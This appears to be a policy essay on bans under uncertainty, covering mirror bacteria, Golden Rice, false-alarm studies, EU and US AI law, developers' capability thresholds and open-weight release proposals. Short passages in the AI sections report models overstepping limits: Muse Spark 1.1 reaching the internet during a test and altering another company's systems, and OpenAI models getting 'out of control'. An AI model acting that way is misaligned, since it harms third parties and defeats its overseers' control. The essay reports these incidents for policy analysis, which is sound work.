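Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) explains that all known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, the components of proteins. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

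In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror cells, warned in *Science* against creating them. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how researchers around the world took up the issue. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, and natural predators might fail too. If the bacterium escaped and multiplied, nobody could find and destroy every cell. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns of irreversible harm to people, animals, crops and entire ecosystems at the same time.

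It is uncertain whether a mirror bacterium could do all this. It might starve, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it, and immune systems might partly recognise it. The 38 scientists argue that it could live on nutrients that both mirror and ordinary life can use.

There is time to settle some of these questions. According to the United Nations University, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board estimated in a March 2026 brief that mirror life is at least a decade away. The Board also warned that the risk would rise sharply once a mirror organism could reproduce.

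#### Where to draw the line

A ban that applied only to complete mirror organisms would allow most useful research. BBC Science Focus explains that mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke fewer immune reactions, so they might make good medicines. Chemists can make these molecules without a living mirror cell. But WHO (2026) notes that complete sets of mirror genes or proteins could be key steps towards a living organism. If researchers may take every step except the last, a single laboratory could take the last one quickly. Banning earlier steps too would widen the safety margin but stop more useful research.

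A rough calculation favours banning the organism itself. Suppose a ban costs society $1 billion a year in lost benefits, and an escape would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly the world's output for a year. The ban is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of an escape by more than

$1 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 1 in 100,000.

The loss may be smaller than $1 billion. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (Rigouts and Becker, 2026) lists more stable medicines, long-term data storage and new bioengineering tools as possible benefits, but mirror molecules might provide some of these without a living cell. A ban on the individual molecules would cause a larger loss and reduce risk less, so the same calculation could favor allowing them.

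#### Who could enforce it

No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and some scientists considered a ban premature. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

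The most concrete limit is a policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July. It prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes germs or other biological agents more dangerous. Creating mirror organisms is one example. Researchers who discover their work may fall under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

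This policy does little to restrain companies that don't want federal money. Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that federal rules generally do not cover privately funded research, apart from work with certain listed germs and toxins. The administration says stopping all such work would require further legislation. The policy also cannot stop laboratories in other countries, except those that want American grants. These gaps matter more for mirror bacteria than for most hazards because one escape could affect everyone.

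The policy's other prohibitions are much less precise, which has made it unpopular. Huxiu reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks it could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. Experts cited in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) warn that it could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A separate rule on mirror organisms would have avoided most of these complaints.

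#### What could lift the ban

Participants at a 2025 conference on Asilomar's legacy said that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Their recommendation puts the burden of proof on the technology's supporters. It has no time limit, while the American policy is due for review at least every four years.

Researchers can collect much of the relevant evidence without making a mirror organism. They can test how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. The American policy also leaves purely computational research legal unless it involves certain foreign countries or institutions. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that other researchers are studying how to detect mirror life. But detecting an escaped organism would not be enough to contain it, so detection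 research is a weak reason to lift a ban.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified (GM) rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and make infections more deadly. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer published the first version in 2000. In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve its cultivation.

No government had specifically banned Golden Rice. Most countries forbid farmers to grow any new GM crop until a regulator approves it, much as they forbid the sale of unlicensed medicines. Researchers could test the rice in greenhouses, field trials and feeding studies before approval. A 2009 study with five adults found that their bodies efficiently converted the rice's beta-carotene into vitamin A. But in 2013 protesters destroyed a Philippine field trial, and in 2015 a journal retracted a study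 of Chinese children because the researchers had not properly informed the families that the rice was genetically modified.

Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman published the best-known estimate of the harm caused by delay in 2014. They calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade by not introducing Golden Rice. Their model included option value, so it allowed for good reasons to wait. To justify the delay, the government would have had to believe that approval carried costs of at least $199 million a year.

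Their estimate is modest compared with the size of the problem. A 2006 study by Alexander Stein and colleagues found that India lost about 2.3 million years of healthy life to vitamin A deficiency annually, and that Golden Rice could prevent between 9% and 59% of this loss. At that rate, 1.4 million years is about 6% of the loss over ten years. Some campaigners have used far larger numbers. In 2013 the writer Bjørn Lomborg cited the 12-year delay alongside about 8 million deaths from vitamin A deficiency worldwide, but this was an estimate of all such deaths, most of which the rice would not have prevented.

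The main objection to Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate is that it treats Golden Rice as ready from the early 2000s. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that people would have had to eat unrealistic amounts of it. In 2005 Syngenta researchers announced a version with up to 23 times as much, but breeders still had to transfer the trait into rice that Asian farmers wanted to grow. In trials around 2013, the modified plants yielded less than ordinary ones. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone therefore blames the delay mainly on problems with the rice rather than on activists or regulators. Other measures were also reducing the need for Golden Rice. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008, before anyone could buy it.

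Supporters reply that strict regulation caused some of the technical delay. Each genetically distinct version needs its own expensive safety file, so breeders had to commit to one early, and it turned out to be a poor one. If they could have tested ten versions outdoors, they might have found a good one years sooner. Both sides are probably partly right, and no one has separated the two causes well enough to say how many people died because of regulation.

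In April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit for Golden Rice, on the grounds that scientists did not agree on its safety, and stopped cultivation until the government could show that it was safe. The US National Academies had concluded in 2016 that the GM foods on the market were no riskier to eat than conventional ones, though this did not cover Golden Rice. The court's standard would be hard for any new crop to meet. Pollen can travel and farmers save seed, so a country might never get rid of the rice completely. But the beta-carotene in the rice is also in carrots, and a few stray plants would do little damage.

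| Question | Recombinant DNA | Blinding lasers | Mirror bacteria | Golden Rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the line? | Precautions rose with the estimated risk, and a few experiments were off limits. | Countries may not use or transfer lasers designed to blind permanently. | The US will not fund the creation of a mirror organism. | Farmers may not grow it without a permit. |
| Who could enforce it? | NIH could withhold grants. | Each government polices its own forces. | US agencies can withhold grants, but have little power over private work. | National regulators and courts can stop cultivation. |
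| What could people learn without crossing it? | They could test the main danger in a secure laboratory. | They could study and even build the weapons. | They can study mirror molecules and use computer models. | They could measure safety and nutrition, but not how many families would eat it. |
| How could it end? | NIH relaxed its rules as evidence came in. | A country can leave with a year's notice. | Evidence of safety or a four-yearly review could change the policy. | A regulator can approve the crop, but a court can revoke the permit. |

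### How often are alarms false?

Golden Rice may be an unusual case, so it would help to know how often precaution turns out to be unnecessary. The European Environment Agency published the most extensive attempt to find out, by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They looked for cases in which someone claimed that a government had regulated a harmless activity or overreacted to a minor risk, and found 88. They accepted only four as false alarms. To count, a case had to involve actual regulation, and later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence" (67% to 95%) that the suspected risk did not exist. Their full list divides as follows:

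| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real. | 28 | Acid rain damages some forests. |
| "The jury is still out." | 32 | Long-term effects of mobile phones were uncertain. |
| Nobody regulated the alleged risk. | 11 | Governments kept recommending the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. |
| The critics considered only part of the risk. | 7 | Nuclear power also produces radioactive waste. |
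| Removing one risk would create another. | 6 | Nitrites in meat can form carcinogens but prevent botulism. |
| The alarm was false. | 4 | Saccharin does not cause cancer in people. |

The four false alarms are 4.5% of the 88 claims, but that percentage doesn't measure how often precaution was wrong. Of the 32 cases with a clear answer about the original risk, four, or 12.5%, were false alarms. If regulators had acted in all 32 undecided cases and every one later proved harmless, the share would be 36 of 64, or 56%. The error rate therefore depends heavily on the undecided cases.

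Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the classification counts many highly uncertain risks as real. He was responding to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently but think the number of false alarms would stay small.

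The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, attacks the study more sharply in a commentary on Cambridge Network. It points out that the required level of confidence is a subjective judgment, and calls the "jury is still out" verdict on GM crops a knee-jerk reaction. The complaint about GM crops has some force, given the long record of safe consumption. But the Alliance wrongly claims that Hansen and Tickner consider the danger of the MMR vaccine an open question. They review the evidence against a link with autism and put the case among the alarms that led to no regulation.

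The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and reports by critics of health scares, so the study tests the critics' examples rather than measuring how often regulators are wrong. It may also miss harmless products that companies abandoned because approval was too expensive, since critics are unlikely to write about products that never existed. A better sample would consist of alarms chosen without knowing how they would turn out. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Allan Mazur came closer to this by following up 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had selected.

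The study also contains little evidence about bans before use. Only one of its four false alarms, the American reluctance to allow food irradiation, resembles such a ban. In another, saccharin got a warning label. In the other two, the government took extra action instead of forbidding something. In 1971 it encouraged farmers to plant more maize because it expected a crop disease to return, and in 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

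The swine flu programme shows that a precaution can be irreversible. After an outbreak at an army base, the government set aside $135 million and vaccinated about 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but some people died or fell seriously ill after vaccination. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly debated the idea. A stockpile would have left the government free to vaccinate or not, but it would have slowed the response if the epidemic had arrived.

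### Can a ban be undone?

Governments and scientists have lifted several restrictions on research. The organisers of the recombinant DNA pause called a conference to reconsider it, and the pause ended there. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then let them proceed about seven months later after a panel of residents examined the evidence. The US government stopped funding some research on dangerous viruses in 2014 and resumed funding it in 2017 under new rules. In all three cases someone was responsible for reviewing the decision, and the researchers still had their laboratories and a strong interest in resuming the work.

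Hansen and Tickner argue that people can quickly catch overregulation, but their own examples are less encouraging. The saccharin warning became law in 1977, and Congress did not remove it until 2000. The delay did limited damage because people could still buy saccharin and other sweeteners. Similarly, food companies could improve hygiene instead of using irradiation. They conclude that good alternatives limit the harm from a false alarm. But a child who lacks vitamin A may have no alternative if supplements don't reach the village.

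Approval in 2021 also came too late for any child whose blindness Golden Rice could have prevented in 2015. Skills can disappear while people wait, too. American utilities almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the late 1970s, mainly for economic reasons rather than because of a ban. When a power company in Georgia built two reactors decades later, they were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because the industry had lost its experienced builders and suppliers. A long prohibition could cause a field of research to lose its expertise in the same way.

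Trust may be the hardest thing to restore after a ban. A 20-year ban signals to the public that a product is dangerous, and people may not believe the government if it later says the product is safe. Researchers can lose confidence too. In 2014 the US government paused funding for scientists who work on dangerous germs. It restored the funding in 2017 and suspended it again in 2025. After these reversals, a student might reasonably avoid the field even if the government lifted every restriction.

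Regular reviews can shorten a mistaken ban, but they also create chances to lift a justified one. Suppose each review of a mistaken ban has a 50% chance of lifting it. With a review every four years, the ban lasts eight years on average. With a review every year, it lasts two. Now suppose the ban is justified, and each review has a 1% chance of lifting it by mistake. The chance that this happens within 40 years is

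1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% with a review every four years, and

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33% with a review every year.

Annual reviews of a ban are probably better if the government can reimpose it after a mistake. But if the first mistake could release an organism that nobody can recall, it is safer to hold fewer reviews and require a higher standard of proof. New evidence should matter more than a fixed schedule in deciding when to hold a review, since a review without new evidence mostly adds another chance of error.

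If officials miss the review date, the American policy of July 2026 stays in force until someone changes it. This is a good default for mirror bacteria, because an accidental end to the ban could be disastrous and the ban stops little useful work. It would be better for the suspension of the tuberculosis projects to expire on a fixed date unless officials gave specific reasons to renew it.

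## How current rules decide what to ban

The American policy on mirror organisms specifies what researchers may not do with federal money, who enforces the rule and how often officials must review it. Rules for AI cover these three points unevenly, and few depend on whether anyone could undo a deployment.

### The practices the EU prohibits

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited eight practices:

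- manipulating people, covertly or deceptively, into decisions likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social situation to change their behaviour in a harmful way
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
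- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with some exceptions

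*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) starts with the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which contained only four bans, on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring by public authorities and real-time identification. Lawmakers added the Act's other original bans during negotiations. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) summarises the bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material that they added in 2026.

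Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, identifies human dignity, privacy and non-discrimination as the values behind the Act's bans. He reads the bans as applying the precautionary principle to risks that no reasonable safeguard could make acceptable. The Act treats other sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets welfare, as "high-risk". Companies may sell systems for these uses if they reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

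Precaution explains only some of the EU's bans. The EU bans employers from using software to read workers' emotions because it considers the practice wrong, and would presumably ban it even if every effect were reversible. Employers could easily uninstall the software, and more research would not remove the objection to being watched in this way. Face databases are a better example of irreversible harm, since people cannot change their faces and nobody can be sure of finding every copy of the data.

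One exception includes a procedure for undoing a mistake. Police may use real-time identification to search for a kidnapped person, prevent a terrorist attack or find a suspect in certain serious crimes, but they need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all data and results, although this cannot undo an arrest they have already made.

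The bans also require more judgment than they appear to. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) writes in *Prohibited practices* that these practices inherently violate fundamental rights, but that applying Article 5 still requires a case-by-case assessment. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a harm is "significant" or a treatment "disproportionate". Once an authority has decided that a practice falls under the article, the provider cannot make it lawful by offering better safeguards.

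The Commission must consider once a year whether the list needs changing. It cannot lift a ban itself, because that takes a new law.

### Where EU law considers reversibility

Reversibility appears in the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses rather than its prohibitions. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list under Article 7, its criteria must include how easily someone could correct or reverse the system's outcome. Outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible under the article.

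Whether an outcome is hard to reverse is too broad a criterion to identify the uses that need the strictest treatment. If a system wrongly refuses a family's welfare claim, the welfare office can pay the money later with interest. If a system recommends a fatal dose of a drug and a patient takes it, nobody can reverse the death. Both outcomes count as hard to reverse. A use that meets the criterion also becomes subject to controls, not a ban.

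The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose models lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" as a characteristic that can make a risk systemic, meaning large enough to affect the whole EU market. Companies that sign the code agree to release a model only after judging its systemic risks acceptable. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that because published weights are so hard to monitor, the code encourages developers who publish them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and user warnings.

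### Ordering a withdrawal or recall

EU authorities can also act against a system that Article 5 does not prohibit. *Article 79*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, sets out the procedure. A national authority that suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can provisionally ban the system from its national market. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that Article 5 prohibits.

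The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and demand access to the model. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, *Article 93* allows the Commission to request safeguards. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

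Such an order could work as quickly on a hosted model as the one that stopped Fable 5, but it could not work as quickly on published weights. Article 3 of the Act defines the recall of an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. It defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Both definitions concern AI systems, and the Act does not separately define the recall of a model, although Article 93 allows the Commission to request one.

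If the same meaning applies to models, a developer could comply with a recall by deleting its files, asking hosting sites to do the same and telling known users to stop. Because the definition depends on a measure's aim, the developer could meet it even if thousands of private copies kept working. National authorities could then order companies to remove the model from products sold in the EU if those products broke the Act's rules. Someone running a copy at home would probably be unaffected. Euro Prospects, a European affairs publication, also says that large questions remain about how to enforce the Act once anyone can download a model.

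Timing weakens the power further. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after announcing the model. The authority must complete an evaluation before the period of 15 working days begins, and that period alone lasts three weeks. To stop such a release, an authority would have to examine the model before its announcement or set a much shorter deadline.

### American law: monitoring, testing and disclosure

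The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided to monitor them instead. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of NTIA's report, describes four options: a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences, and compulsory staged release. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to detect dangers and respond to them.

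Monitoring can reveal a danger that the government can no longer prevent. In Sunstein's terms, the government chose to learn more without securing the option to act on everything it learned. This is still a reasonable choice if most dangerous abilities appear in closed models first, because officials can then study them before open models have them.

The chapter also shows how a measurable trigger can fail to cover a serious harm. The government's category of "dual-use foundation models" included only models with at least 10 billion parameters, and the image models that people use to make child sexual abuse material are well below that size. A rule based on size would have been easy to apply, but it would not have addressed one of the best-documented harms of open weights.

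By 2026 the federal government was testing some advanced models before release. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls this review programme secretive and "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses may face export controls or some other intervention. The programme apparently excludes even highly capable open-weight models.

MacCarthy finds the exclusion hard to defend. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after making the model publicly available through an API. It planned to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. If a similar problem came to light four weeks after that release, Meta could correct its own service but not the downloaded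 copies.

He also argues that mandatory reviews would need a ban on models that fail them. He thinks a US ban could work because most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services. Some object that only law-abiding people would comply, but he replies that gun control faces the same objection and still saves lives. The comparison is only partly convincing, because police can seize a gun but not every copy of a file.

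The most important state laws rely on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

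New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but has a 72-hour reporting deadline. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

California had also considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but only the copies under their control, so publishing the weights would not have violated it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Neither of the laws that passed bans a release for being irreversible. Incident reports can help a provider correct a hosted model, but for published weights they mostly help the next developer.

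### The laboratories' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that sets capability thresholds. Toh and Jain point out that these policies specify what the developer must do as a model becomes more capable, but contain little about who else may have the capability.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
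|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | Separate levels for help with known and with novel chemical or biological weapons, and others for automated AI research | "High" if a model could strengthen existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open new ones | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as biology, hacking and manipulation |
| Evidence | Tests of the model and expert judgement | Automated tests, followed by closer expert evaluation | Regular early-warning tests and a wider risk assessment |
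| Consequence | Stronger safeguards and a published account of the remaining risk | Safeguards before release at High, and already during development at Critical | Release only after a review finds the remaining risk acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal governance bodies |

A model that crosses a threshold is therefore banned from release until its safeguards are good enough, like a medicine awaiting its licence. The company decides when they are good enough and, unlike a medicines regulator, profits from the release.

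Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, irreversibility helps determine which risks the company tracks closely. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel the harm at once or could not repair it. This last condition helps select the risks that get thresholds, including biological weapons and hacking. But it tends to leave out gradual harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, which can become hard to reverse by the time anyone measures them.

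The companies have revised these rules several times, sometimes in ways that weaken them. Anthropic originally promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it stopped promising to pause regardless of what its competitors did, arguing that a pause by one company could leave AI development to less careful ones. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks and allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks in September 2025.

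OpenAI tightened its procedures after its models got out of control in 2026. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. It also prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use.

All these policies are easier to change than a law, which helps when a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing. But a company can also change its policy just when following it becomes expensive, so a voluntary threshold offers the least protection when rivals are about to release something similar.

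### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the biology threshold

Anthropic's lower biology threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, mainly for people with only basic technical training. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached it. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it had to apply the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, which could do far more damage than past disasters. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed this threshold.

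The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). But he doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden, large jump in ability ahead of time.

His doubt is reasonable because nobody can test the dangerous ability directly. Anthropic cannot ask volunteers to build a new biological weapon, so it has to use safer tasks that require some of the same knowledge and judge how well they represent the real one. If ability grows slowly, models should do noticeably better on these tasks before they can help with a weapon, which would alert the company. But the company might get no warning if a new model can suddenly combine many steps, because the previous model looked safe.

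More realistic evidence takes longer to collect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence about practical skill than a written test, but it used models from mid-2025 and provides little evidence about experts trying to make something new. By the time a similar trial of Mythos 5.2 was complete, Anthropic would probably have released a successor.

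Failing to detect a dangerous model matters much less if the developer can still correct it. Suppose a test misses 20% of the models that cross a danger threshold. If the developer hosts the model and corrects it after one month, the average exposure per dangerous model is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 months. If the developer has published the weights and they remain useful to attackers for three years, the average is 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 months.

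To bring the exposure from published weights down to 0.2 months, the test could miss only

0.2 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.6%

of dangerous models instead of 20%. No current biology test is likely to be that good. A developer could compensate by setting the threshold lower for open weights, so that a model has to look much safer before publication. Anthropic's test may therefore be good enough for a model that stays on servers under its control, but not for one that anyone can download.

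### Proposals that take irreversibility into account

Several proposals would treat hosted models and published weights differently. Toh and Jain divide AI into three tiers. Models for learning could have open weights. More capable models for research and business would require registration and other controls. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and only through a hosted service.

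Toh and Jain would sort models into tiers by capability, by how independently they act, by the field they are used in, and by their purpose and safety record. The strictest result on any one measure would set the tier, so a model with modest abilities could end up in the top tier if it can acquire resources or change its own deployment. They want an independent body to set the tiers, because companies that classify their own models lack outside checks and legislators act slowly. If people can remove a model's safeguards, it would move up a tier until the developer supplied better evidence. Toh and Jain do not give cutoffs for most of these measures, so two evaluators could sort the same model differently.

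Özcan and colleagues also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Their main reason is that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can publish a similar one after minimal testing. A common standard would prevent this if it bound both companies. They want AI safety institutes and other experts to define the thresholds, and governments to enforce the rules.

The most detailed proposal is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced group could turn it into after release, and to set stricter thresholds for open weights than for hosted models. Their red lines, taken from a companion framework, define unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale manipulation. "Yellow lines" are early signs that a model may be approaching a red line.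 If a model crosses a red line, it falls into the red zone and developers have to delay its release. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, the model's tools or the way they release it.

It makes sense in principle to consider society's capacity to absorb harm, since the same hacking model is less dangerous where companies update their software promptly. But a developer cannot publish weights only for well-defended countries, so it would have to consider the places least able to cope. Tse and colleagues do not specify how it should do this. They do acknowledge that if a model is found to belong in the red zone after release, only the wider ecosystem can respond.

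Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, would block far fewer releases. He founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and strongly supports open weights. He would normally let developers publish and place duties on whoever controls each later step, such as the company that decides which data an AI agent can access. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol each have their own duties.

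Buytaert nevertheless accepts that releasing weights could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. He would let a government block a release if clear evidence gave a positive answer to both of these questions:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than existing tools already do?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, instead of moving the model to another country or channel?

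As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one eventually would.

The two questions cover marginal risk and whether a ban would work, which many proposals leave out. However, the second question could stop governments from ever acting, since each could argue that an equivalent model will soon come out elsewhere. It also doesn't specify whether a delay of a few months counts as a meaningful reduction.

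| Proposal | Measurable trigger | Who decides | How a restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toh and Jain's tiers | Partly. They suggest kinds of tests but few cutoffs. | Preferably an independent evaluation body | The developer supplies better evidence of safety. |
| Özcan and colleagues' tiered release | Not yet. Experts would have to define the thresholds. | Expert bodies set standards and governments enforce them | The developer shows that it can manage the risks. |
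| Tse and colleagues' zones | Partly. Red lines feed into an overall judgement. | The developer | A new evaluation moves the model out of the red zone. |
| Buytaert's two questions | No. "Much easier" and "meaningfully" need definitions. | A government | He gives no procedure, but a ban would lose its justification if either answer changed. |

None of these proposals sets a deadline for the next decision. A developer could wait indefinitely for a new evaluation, and a regulator without time to carry one out could turn a temporary suspension into a permanent ban. Allowing release automatically after a missed deadline would also be dangerous, because the release could not be reversed. One compromise would let the developer ask a court to set a deadline for the decision while the weights stay private.

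### Free speech and licences for weights

In the United States, any law requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block publication in advance instead of punishing unlawful publication afterwards.

The closest earlier case concerns encryption. In the 1990s the mathematics student Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but the government treated this as an export that needed a licence and refused to grant one. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, a district court found that his paper and the program's source code were both speech, and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court later withdrew that decision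 to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the judges ruled again, so the case set no binding precedent.

Hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading billions of model weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, and that a law could restrict their transmission because of what they do. Courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code, which people can read. But the Abundance Institute, a policy group that supports new technologies, told NTIA that publishers have a protected interest in sharing weights. It compared weights to compiled software, which also communicates information to a computer.

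Whether the First Amendment allows restrictions on releasing a model may not depend only on whether its weights are speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but does protect text that people produce with a language model as a tool. They classify restrictions on open release or API access as administrative prior restraints. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

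Irreversibility already matters in the law on blocking publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing secret documents about the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Published model weights could meet the last part of that standard, since nobody can retrieve them. The government would struggle to meet the rest, because a model usually makes an attack more likely without making it certain or immediate.

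If courts treat weights as speech, a licensing system would probably also need the safeguards that the Supreme Court required for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove there that the law did not protect it. For AI, these safeguards would provide a decision-maker, a deadline and a way to lift the ban, which proposals for open weights often lack. They would also leave regulators little time for testing. A laboratory trial with novices takes months, so regulators would need developers to submit models well before the planned release, or would have to decide on weaker evidence.

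Laws that only require disclosure are easier to defend but can still be challenged. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that states may violate the First Amendment by forcing AI companies to publish information, and describes California as an early test case. The constitutional limits do not apply to a company's decision to keep its weights private or a hosting site's decision to remove them.
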